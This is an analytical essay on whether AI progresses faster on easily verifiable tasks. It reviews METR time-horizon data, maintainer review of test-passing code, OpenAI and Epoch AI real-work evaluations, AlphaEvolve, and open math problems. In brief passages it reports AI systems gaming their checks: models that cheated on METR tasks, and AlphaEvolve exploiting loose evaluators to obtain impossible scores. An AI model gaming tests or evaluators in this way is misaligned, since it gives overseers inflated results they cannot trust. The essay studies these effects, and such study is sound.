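The tasks that are easy to check average 12.5 points above the prediction, and the others average 7.5 points below it. In a large sample, a gap like this would suggest that being easy to check helps.

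The analyst had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, rate each real task on about 25 factors, most of them yes/no. The model worked inside the task's computing environment with the tools an agent would have. The factors included whether an agent could check its exact score using few resources and without limit, whether the score could rise in small steps, whether the agent could recover from any mistake, and whether the task needed new ideas. The analyst compared these ratings with residuals averaged over two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex).

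The ratings predicted almost nothing. Before running the full analysis, the analyst had picked three factors as the most promising, including Greenblatt's category without the restriction to software. All three had small effects with wide confidence intervals, and one effect was in the wrong direction. In the wider set, the only factor that was significant in the expected direction was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, and it was only just significant, on one of three statistical measures.

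The null result calls for caution mainly because a program can grade every task in the suite. The analysis therefore compares tasks that have good checks with tasks that have slightly better ones, and cannot show what happens when there is no check. Many of the factors also describe what the agent can check while it works, but a developer may be able to grade a task automatically and use it for training even when the agent cannot see its score. This makes the result more relevant to Greenblatt's idea that agents benefit from checking their own work than to verifier's law, which is about training.

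The ratings may also have been poor. Some factors were vague, the analyst spot-checked only a few ratings, and GPT-5.4 did not have reference solutions that might have shown how much new thinking a task required. Models that cheated scored zero, even on tasks they might have been able to solve honestly.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as the time a task takes humans increases from 2 to 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. METR's formula assumes a steady rise throughout, so some of its prediction errors may only reflect the wrong shape of curve.

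The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move time horizons by a factor of 2.3. In the example above, if a task listed at one hour really took people 2.3 hours, the predicted success rate should be 61% instead of 75%. That 14-point error could hide the effect of a good check. (The doubling time is much more reliable, since it moved by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis.)

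Adjusting for human time could remove part of the effect the analyst is looking for. If a task without feedback takes people twice as long because they can't tell whether they are on the right track, the formula already predicts a lower success rate for AI. The residual then shows only whether missing feedback harms AI more than it harms people.

The analyst still believes that agents are unusually strong at some kinds of task, but now thinks that simple, measurable properties are a poor way to identify them. The analyst's best guess is that agents do well on software tasks that resemble their training and on those where they can improve a solution in small steps.

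Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* provides some evidence that training matters. It found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It did not find this on WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, even though a program can score that benchmark too. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on WeirdML's set-up, in which models have no external tools. But the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect.

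### METR's judgement tasks

In a later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), METR evaluated public models on skills relevant to speeding up AI research. It had added much longer tasks, as well as more open-ended, less checkable ones that call for judgement.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, and that the length of task models could complete had been doubling about every four months. But models did poorly on two tasks that need judgement. METR's researchers considered none of the AI evaluations that models designed useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

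METR's own description of the evaluation designs is less negative. Newsroom America quotes it as rating newer models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This rating and the result of zero can both be true if the bar is lower than the standard for designs METR would use. A result of zero would also be less bad if METR's researchers rarely find a colleague's first proposal useful.

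These results show that models perform worse on judgement tasks, but not that they improve more slowly on them. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year. Over the same year, evaluation designs went from clearly below the bar to borderline above it, and nobody can say whether that is more or less than an eightfold improvement. A pass/fail bar can also hide progress. If the bar is 6 out of 10 and models improve from 2 to 5, every design still fails. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

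The two judgement tasks may also differ in how easily models can be trained to do them. If experts agreed on the quality of a few thousand philosophical arguments, a developer could reward a model for matching their scores, much as DeepSeek trained its proof verifier. To reward a model for designing a new evaluation, someone would have to decide whether the evaluation measures anything worth knowing, which may require building it and trying it on several models.

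In an earlier test, in June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Software benchmarks usually come with those choices already made. Open-ended tasks may therefore be harder because the model must also decide what to aim for, and not only because the results are harder to grade.

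Mythos 5 also sometimes misread nuanced instructions on the difficult software tasks, even though those tasks had an automatic check.

### Code that passes the tests but fails review

Tasks that need judgement may simply be harder than checkable ones. Comparing two graders on the same code avoids this problem. An early example is METR's 2025 study of 18 open-source tasks, which found that agents often wrote working code that the projects could not easily use.

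In March 2026, METR followed this up with a note on code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a larger benchmark (linked from METR's *February 2026 progress report*, 2026). According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the projects' maintainers rejected half of these changes because the code quality was poor or the changes broke a project's conventions.

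A benchmark score based on tests can greatly overstate how often an agent writes acceptable code. If an agent passes the tests on 80% of tasks and maintainers would reject half of that work, the agent produces acceptable code on only 40% of tasks. Human programmers also write code that passes tests but fails review, so the 50% rejection rate needs to be compared with the rate for human work.

Rejection after one round of review is also stricter than ordinary practice, in which a reviewer asks for changes and the programmer makes them. A wrongly formatted file, which may take a minute to fix, counts the same as a badly designed solution, which may have to be rewritten. METR (2026) acknowledges that its main task suite also has no tasks with repeated interaction between the agent and a person.

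This evidence shows that the choice of grader can produce a large gap even when the models, tasks and code are identical. It also suggests how training could cause such gaps. If a developer rewards a model only for passing tests, training gives the model no incentive to follow a project's naming conventions or write maintainable code, so its score can rise much faster than the usefulness of its work.

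Some of these complaints would be easy to turn into rewards. A program can check formatting and measure test coverage, and a grading model could compare new code with a project's written conventions, though maintainers may still disagree about whether a design is good. A rejection for poor quality therefore shows only that the existing tests don't verify that quality, not that it can't be verified.

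### Tasks that researchers delegate at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examines work that the company's staff had given to coding agents. It describes how these agents were speeding up AI research and where their performance remained uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the following estimates of how often agents completed a task without human intervention.

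| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. If the tasks were otherwise comparable, the length of tasks agents could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. That is fast progress on real work, and it is compatible with the four-month doubling time on METR's tasks, which would give a 3.4-fold increase over the same period.

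The tasks may not be comparable, though, because staff choose what to delegate. As agents improve, people may trust them with harder work, which would make progress look slower than it was. People may also learn which requests agents handle well and how to word them, which would make progress look faster.

AI can be useful even when it needs human intervention. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes an earlier OpenAI finding that, over the previous six months, more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. These interventions may have ranged from correcting a serious mistake to supplying a detail missing from the request.

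OpenAI also broke its estimates down by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a trained model and delivers its answers to users.

This ordering does not match how verifiable the tasks are. Serving code meets Wei's criteria fairly well, because a program can compare its output with an older version's and measure its speed, which provides a graded reward. Some tests need scarce hardware, and some faults may appear only when many people use the system at once, but much of the work is checkable. Monitoring a training run takes more judgement, because an agent has to decide whether an unusual reading is a real problem, and the answer may become clear only hours later.

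A simpler explanation is that the serving tasks were longer or harder. The formula and invented model from METR's method above give a predicted success rate of 79% for a 45-minute task and 25% for a 16-hour task. Length alone would therefore explain both figures if monitoring tasks typically took 45 minutes and serving tasks typically took 16 hours, or two working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the serving tasks as complex.

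Monitoring may also have a high success rate because most runs have no faults. If four runs in five have none, an agent that always reports "no problem" is right 80% of the time but misses every fault. Separate success rates for runs with and without faults would show whether agents can detect them.

Models perform much worse on these delegated tasks than benchmark trends would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate their time horizons on METR's tasks. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. At a ratio of 33, an estimated horizon of eight hours would correspond to an observed horizon of about 15 minutes. Naam also found that the gap grew from June to October, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose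 much more slowly than the benchmark trend.

At high success rates, a slightly stricter standard can shorten the time horizon a great deal, so a ratio of 33 does not mean that the benchmark overstates the models' success rate by anything like that factor. The invented model with a four-hour horizon at 50% has an 80% horizon of about 42 minutes. If reviewers reject 15% of its otherwise successful work, whatever the length of the task, the model must succeed at 94% of tasks before review to reach 80% after it. The formula then gives a horizon of 7.5 minutes, which is almost six times shorter.

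Of 19 software tasks in METR's own suite that would each take people more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only 4 reliably, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

### Epoch AI's own work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. The tasks are ones that employees do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. Models have to find the relevant context and use the necessary tools, and Epoch AI judges the results by the standards it applies to human work.

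In October 2026, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the tasks' rubrics. The next month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that led the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

A model can satisfy most of a rubric and still produce work that isn't ready to use. Suppose a research plan meets 13 of 20 criteria, but one of the seven it misses is choosing a question that the available data can answer. Training could still reward this plan more than one that meets only 5 criteria, even though an employer who needs a finished plan might reject both.

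The employee standard is also of little use for measuring the speed of progress. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, had tried to automate parts of his own job the previous February, and AI failed every task. Models were still below the standard in November, but the later tests used more tasks and gave partial credit, so the two results do not show how much models had improved in between.

Hong and colleagues give ease of grading as only one reason for the gap between benchmark scores and real work. They also point out that designers often set a benchmark's difficulty by what earlier AI could do, not by what people can do, and that developers sometimes train models for particular benchmarks. A model could therefore do badly at Epoch AI's tasks even if a program could grade them perfectly, because it had never practised finding a document among an organisation's files or working out which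 colleague's instructions were current.

### Three explanations of the gap

The gap between checkable work and judgement-based work has at least three possible causes. Developers may have had less reward signal for training on judgement-based work, as verifier's law implies. Judgement-based work may also be harder or less clearly specified. Finally, people may grade it more strictly than programs grade benchmarks. The table shows which of these factors differ between the two sides of each comparison.

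| Comparison | Training signal | Difficulty and specification | Grading standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks within METR's suite | Differs little | Differs, after adjusting for length | Same |
| METR's software tasks and judgement tasks | Probably differs | Differs | Differs |
| Tests and maintainers judging the same code | Same | Same | Differs |
| OpenAI's monitoring and serving tasks | Unknown | Probably differs | Similar |
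| METR's suite and OpenAI's delegated tasks | Probably differs | Differs | Differs |
| Ordinary benchmarks and Epoch AI's work tasks | Probably differs | Differs | Differs |

Stricter grading has the clearest support, because maintainers rejected code that had already passed the tests. The evidence for specification is more circumstantial. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* cites agents that wrote a web browser, wrote a C compiler or converted a huge game to run on another system. These projects would take people weeks or months, and agents did better on them than their measured time horizons would suggest. All had very clear specifications. An existing game, for example, shows in detail how the new version should behave.

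The effects of clear specifications and training signal are hard to separate, however, because a precise specification makes tests easier to write. For example, agents do better on MirrorCode, a benchmark of software replication, than on METR's own suite. METR suggested that this is because MirrorCode's tasks have a precise, checkable specification, because AI companies already train on similar tasks, or both.

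None of the comparisons in the table isolates the effect of training signal, which is how verifier's law explains better performance on checkable tasks. OpenAI's breakdown by type of work comes closest to a counterexample because agents did worse on the more checkable category, but the categories also differed in difficulty, which could hide an advantage from training.

The explanations also lead to different forecasts. If the main problem is a lack of training signal, AI should get better at judgement-based work quickly once developers build good graders for it. If agents mostly lack context, better access to documents and colleagues could help without any new training. If strict grading causes most of the gap, AI is no further behind on judgement-based work than before, but benchmark scores have overstated how much checkable work it can do to a professional standard.

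An experiment could separate the effects of a stricter standard, poorer specification and missing training signal by changing one thing at a time. Suppose an agent attempts 100 software tasks with detailed specifications, and 80 of its solutions pass the tests. Experienced reviewers accept only 40 of those 80, so the stricter standard accounts for a loss of 40. The agent then attempts the same tasks from the brief requests a colleague might write, and reviewers accept 25, so poorer specification accounts for another 15. Finally, the researchers train one copy of the model with test results as the reward and another with the reviewers' verdicts. Both copies get the same number of training attempts and are then given new tasks. If reviewers accept far more work from the second copy, the model lacked training signal for the qualities they value. If the two copies do equally well, a better grader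 would not have been enough to close the gap.

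## Open problems that a program can check

Wei's strongest claim is that AI will soon solve any solvable problem that meets all five criteria. Researchers can test this claim one problem at a time. Wei's main example, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, is AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind (2025) announced on May 14.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve uses language models to write programs and a separate program, the evaluator, to score them. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop:

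1. A person writes the evaluator and supplies a starting program, which can be very crude.
2. The system picks a program from its database, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them all in a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes to the chosen program.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores the result.
5. The new program and its score go into the database, and the system returns to step 2. It favours high scorers but keeps some variety.

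For many mathematical problems, the programs in the database are search methods rather than answers. Each program gets the best answer so far and a fixed time to improve it, such as 1,000 seconds. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that one slow call to a language model can then start a search through millions of candidates, using little compute for each.

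### Packing 11 hexagons

Before AlphaEvolve, the smallest regular hexagon known to hold 11 regular hexagons with sides of length 1 had sides of length 3.943. AlphaEvolve found a way to pack them into a regular hexagon with sides of length 3.931.

A packing is a list of 33 numbers, two coordinates and an angle for each of the 11 small hexagons. To check it, a program confirms that all 66 corners lie inside the outer hexagon and that none of the 55 pairs of small hexagons overlap. Two hexagons don't overlap if some line parallel to one of their sides separates them, so each pair takes only a little arithmetic.

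- **Objective truth:** geometry settles whether the hexagons fit and how large the outer one is.
- **Fast to verify:** the whole check takes a fraction of a second.
- **Scalable to verify:** any number of computers can check different packings at once.
- **Low noise:** the only error comes from rounding, and a small safety margin removes it.
- **Continuous reward:** a packing with sides of 3.94 is better than one with sides of 3.95. An evaluator can also score arrangements that don't fit yet by how much they overlap, as Georgiev and colleagues did with spheres.

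### Search without training

AlphaEvolve does not change the language model's parameters. It stores its progress on a problem in a database of programs, so the model is no better at packing hexagons afterwards. This is acceptable because, as Wei points out, training and test are the same problem here. People want the answer to that problem, and nobody has an answer to memorise. In ordinary machine learning, the lack of improvement would be a failure, because developers test a model on new problems to make sure it hasn't just memorised the old ones.

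Search is less demanding than training because it needs to find a solution only once. Suppose a model finds a better packing once in 100,000 attempts. That is enough for a search, but with groups of 16 attempts, GRPO would learn from only about one group in 6,000. Search can also use slower checks. Novikov and colleagues consider it practical to spend about 100 hours of computing on one evaluation, because thousands of calls to the language model are enough, whereas DeepSeek scored 5.3 million attempts to train R1-Zero. Errors in the check also do less lasting harm, since people can closely examine one final answer but not millions of rewards.

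AlphaEvolve's results are relevant to Wei's prediction about which problems AI will solve. They provide little evidence that ease of training is proportional to verifiability, because the search involves no training.

### How often AlphaEvolve succeeds

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them, beat it on about 20% and fell short on about 5%. They also tested it on 54 sizes of matrix multiplication, where the aim is to use as few multiplications of single numbers as possible. It matched the record in 38 cases, beat it in 14 and fell short in 2. Its best-known success was multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs.

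The team selected these problems as suitable for the method, so the 20% success rate does not apply to open problems in general.

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, some already solved. It rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. They also describe the failures, many of which the system overcame only after an expert gave it a hint.

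One problem is to find a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to *n*. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} does this for *n* = 6. The score is the square of the set's size divided by *n*, here 16/6 = 2.67, and lower is better. The record was 2.6571, and AlphaEvolve could not beat it alone. After the researchers gave it code for a known family of such sets, it reached 2.6390. On another problem, the researchers only had to tell it how good a construction was possible for it to find one, but nobody can give that hint for an open problem.

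Experts in the subject consistently got better results from AlphaEvolve than other users. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours to set up a typical problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A good evaluator may take a lot of work to build, even for a problem that is easy to check in principle.

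AlphaEvolve also exploited loose evaluators. The first problem the team attempted involved integrals, which the evaluator estimated numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a wildly irregular function whose integrals the evaluator misestimated, giving it an impossibly high score. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only functions made of flat steps of fixed width. In other problems, the evaluator tested a condition such as "this function is positive everywhere" only at selected points, so AlphaEvolve could exploit the gaps between them. Even a problem in pure mathematics can therefore fail the low-noise criterion once someone turns it into code.

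They conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that people could already find using standard ideas, given enough time and effort, but that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

### Epoch AI's list of open problems

A list of problems fixed in advance gives a fairer success rate than a collection of announcements. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems describes such a list, which has contained 50 problems since July 31, 2026. Mathematicians had seriously tried to solve each problem, and each comes with a program that can check a proposed solution.

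At least three of the 50 fell within three weeks:

- **A Hadamard matrix of order 668.** This is a square grid of 668 rows in which every entry is 1 or −1 and every two rows agree in exactly half their places. Epoch AI provisionally credits AI, after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and Claude.
- **The inverse Galois problem for the group M23.** The task is to find a polynomial whose roots have a particular kind of symmetry. Epoch AI first credited people, because the authors could not separate their own reasoning from the AI's.
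- **An elliptic curve of rank at least 30.** Epoch AI credits people and AI jointly.

Of the problems on the list, the Hadamard matrix best confirms Wei's claim. A program can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly, count how many pairs are wrong in a failed attempt, and confirm a complete solution with certainty. By Wei's definitions the problem meets all five criteria, and it was solved 13 months after the essay.

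Epoch AI guesses in *About FrontierMath* that between 10% and 40% of the other problems are unsolvable, often because a program can confirm that an object exists but not that it doesn't. It later removed one problem because it was no longer confident that a small enough counterexample existed, and two others because their verifiers would have missed correct solutions.

The tally also depends on judgement. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced that AI had solved a problem that the two mathematicians who posed it had tried and failed to solve, but Epoch AI later decided that the problem was not notable enough and removed it from the list.

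### The elliptic curve record

An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, and mathematicians want to know which of its solutions are fractions. One solution is *x* = 3, *y* = 5, because 25 = 27 − 2. A standard construction turns it into more solutions, such as *x* = 129/100, *y* = 383/1000. Every fractional solution of this equation comes from that one starting point, so the curve has rank 1. A curve of rank 32 has 32 independent starting points.

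The record for the rank of an elliptic curve over the rational numbers rose from 28 in 2006 to 29 in 2024. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* reports that Claude and two Anthropic employees, Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell, posted a curve of rank at least 30 on August 20, 2026 and one of rank at least 31 three days later. Bischoff writes in *Anthropic's AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Claude broke the record in days, after mathematicians had searched for years. By October 17, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had reached 32, according to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026).

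The proof that the rank is at least 32 fits on one page. *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) gives the curve's equation and 32 points, and a computer can quickly confirm that the points lie on the curve and are independent. Showing that the rank is exactly 32 is much harder and relies on two unproved conjectures.

The November 19, 2026, entry in *Transformation*, a weekly Quanta Magazine column, presents the race as evidence of AI's current limits. All the new curves came from a technique that Elkies introduced in 2006, which slices a particular surface to find promising curves. Li has since found several other useful surfaces, and estimates that searchers have searched about 10¹⁹ curves. They have found only three of rank 32 or more. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the three, sees no hint of a method that could settle the question.

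Epoch AI had included the problem hoping that solving it would take "a useful new idea", but AI solved it without one. The result still supports Wei's claim, which does not mention new ideas, but the problem fits Greenblatt's narrower category of tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

The race also shows a weakness in the fifth criterion, which is that a score can put solutions in the right order without helping anyone find a better one. A program can sort curves by rank, as Wei's wording requires, but two nearly identical equations can have very different ranks, so making small changes to a curve of rank 31 is not a promising way to find one of rank 32.

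### Proofs that pass or fail

A proof checker such as Lean is objective and usually fast, and many copies can run at once. But it only accepts or rejects, so a long proof with one missing step gets the same result as nonsense.

The first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appeared in September 2026. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in the 1990s, so the task was known to be possible and the agents had a human proof to follow. A long proof also divides into smaller statements that the checker can accept one by one, so an unfinished proof can earn partial credit.

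The Riemann hypothesis says that all the important points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line. These points are closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. There was no known proof to follow until November 20, 2026, when Alpöge proved the hypothesis with internal Claude models, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026). In August, Anthropic had proved that more than two-thirds of these points lie on the line, a result cited in *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). Raising that share as a graded score would not have been enough to prove the hypothesis, because even a share of 100%, in the limiting sense mathematicians use for infinite sets, would allow exceptions.

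Several of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize, are still open, according to a November 2026 Yam News report. They include the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, half of the Yang–Mills problem, and P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. OpenAI has published partial results on the first two.

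Success rates give a better sense of proportion than famous cases:

| Test in 2026 | Who or what checks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 open problems that OpenAI gave a model | Lean for 42% of the released results | About 6% fully solved |
| 68 open Erdős problems, GPT-6 Astra | Lean | 3% |
| 10 research problems with known short proofs, GPT-6 Astra | Expert reviewers | 70% |

The figures in the first row come from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI released results on 372 problems in October and said it had fully solved 63% of them, or about 234. When Leech and colleagues wrote the paper, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements given to Lean matched the original problems.

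The second row comes from *FrontierMath Erdős*, for which Adamczewski and Bloom chose difficult problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and allowed $300 of computing for each. Four other AI systems solved none of them. The last row comes from First Proof (2026), a project in which 30 experts graded the answers.

GPT-6 Astra did far better on First Proof, which people graded, than on the Erdős problems, where Lean checked the proofs. The obvious reason is that the Erdős problems were harder. No one had solved them, while First Proof chose problems with known proofs of at most 12 pages. The model also had to write its Erdős proofs in a formal language. Ease of checking therefore reveals little about whether a model can solve a particular problem today.

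### Whether graded reward was needed

AlphaEvolve needs a graded score to choose which programs to vary, and a finer score can help. In one problem, the aim is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. If the score counts only touching pairs, two cylinders that almost touch score the same as two that are far apart. Georgiev and colleagues got better results, and faster, by scoring the distances between cylinders.

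The proofs show that AI can solve problems without such a score. OpenAI said that most of its October results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Only 21% were counterexamples, which a search like AlphaEvolve's could look for. Most of the others were general proofs.

A model can make progress on an open problem by choosing smaller questions. *Thinking Like a Mathematician* (2026) describes an AI workflow that sets itself intermediate questions and revises them when it finds counterexamples. The workflow settled three open problems, dating from 1970, 1989 and 2014. Earlier runs without this structure had failed on two of them, but other conditions also differed, so the structure may not have been the only cause.

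Training may still have used partial credit, for example from trained proof graders like DeepSeek's. But a person who wants to solve a particular problem doesn't have to supply a graded score for it, so Wei's five criteria are too strict as a list of what AI can solve. Dropping the fifth, the graded score, would make them too loose, since finding a 128-bit encryption key meets the other four. The solver seems to need a way to tell that it is getting closer, and its own knowledge of mathematics can sometimes provide this as well as an evaluator can.

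### What "solved" means when nobody knows the optimum

AlphaEvolve can set a record without showing that nothing better exists. The table compares some of AlphaEvolve's records with limits that mathematicians have proved. The limit for packing hexagons comes from area alone, since 11 unit hexagons cannot fit in a hexagon with sides shorter than √11.

| Problem | Old record | AlphaEvolve | Proven limit | Share of gap closed |
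|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side of a hexagon that holds 11 others | 3.943 | 3.931 | 3.317 | 2% |
| Spheres that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | 868 | 0.4% |
| Set of numbers with all differences up to *n* | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | 2.434 | 8% |
| An autocorrelation constant, from mathematical analysis | 0.8892 | 0.961 | 1 | 65% |

AlphaEvolve may have done well despite the small percentages, because the proven limits may be far from what is achievable. For example, the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 unit hexagons could have sides of 3.93 or of 3.8.

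Records on open problems can be provisional. For the autocorrelation constant, AlphaEvolve first reached 0.8962 in a quick experiment, and two other researchers then reached 0.9016 with a different method. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for several more hours and got 0.961, and they expect further improvement. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a similar open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 problems.

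Wei's hexagon problem does not test a forecast, whether "solved" means finding the smallest packing or only beating the old record. Read literally, the problem is to find the smallest packing, which does not meet the five criteria because no quick check can confirm that a packing is the smallest. AlphaEvolve had already beaten the old record two months before Wei made the prediction.

Epoch AI uses the looser meaning of "solved", which counts a record-breaking problem as solved the first time the record is beaten. That is reasonable for a list of records that people have tried hard to beat, but a forecast needs a target named beforehand. The Hadamard matrix problem doesn't have this difficulty, because a matrix either has the required property or doesn't.

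### Problems that would count against the claim

Most famous open problems would be only weak evidence against Wei's claim if they were still open in July 2030, five years after the essay. The Hodge conjecture has no graded score, and nobody knows whether it has a proof. The record of 3.931 for the hexagons might last because it is the best possible, and a curve of rank 33 may not exist.

Problems that people have already solved make better tests if the AI has not seen the answers. AlphaEvolve, for example, twice failed to match known records in matrix multiplication. It needed 156 multiplications to multiply two 6 × 6 matrices, while the record was 153. If AI keeps failing to match such records, that would count against the claim, but AI has a good chance of closing a gap that small.

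A harder test would be a puzzle with a hidden solution. Suppose someone colours the 480 inner edges of a 16 × 16 grid of tiles at random, cuts the tiles apart and shuffles them. A program can count the matching edges in any arrangement in a fraction of a second, and an arrangement with 460 matches ranks above one with 450. The puzzle meets all five criteria, and it has a solution because the maker started from one. But an arrangement with 470 matches may have hardly any tiles in the right place, so a search that always tries to raise the score can get stuck.

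If serious attempts with AI still failed on such a puzzle in 2030, Wei could defend the claim only by saying that "solvable" means solvable with a realistic amount of computing. To prepare for that reply, puzzle makers could publish a series of puzzles now, from sizes that ordinary programs can already solve to sizes far too large for them, and ask Wei's supporters to predict which ones AI will solve.
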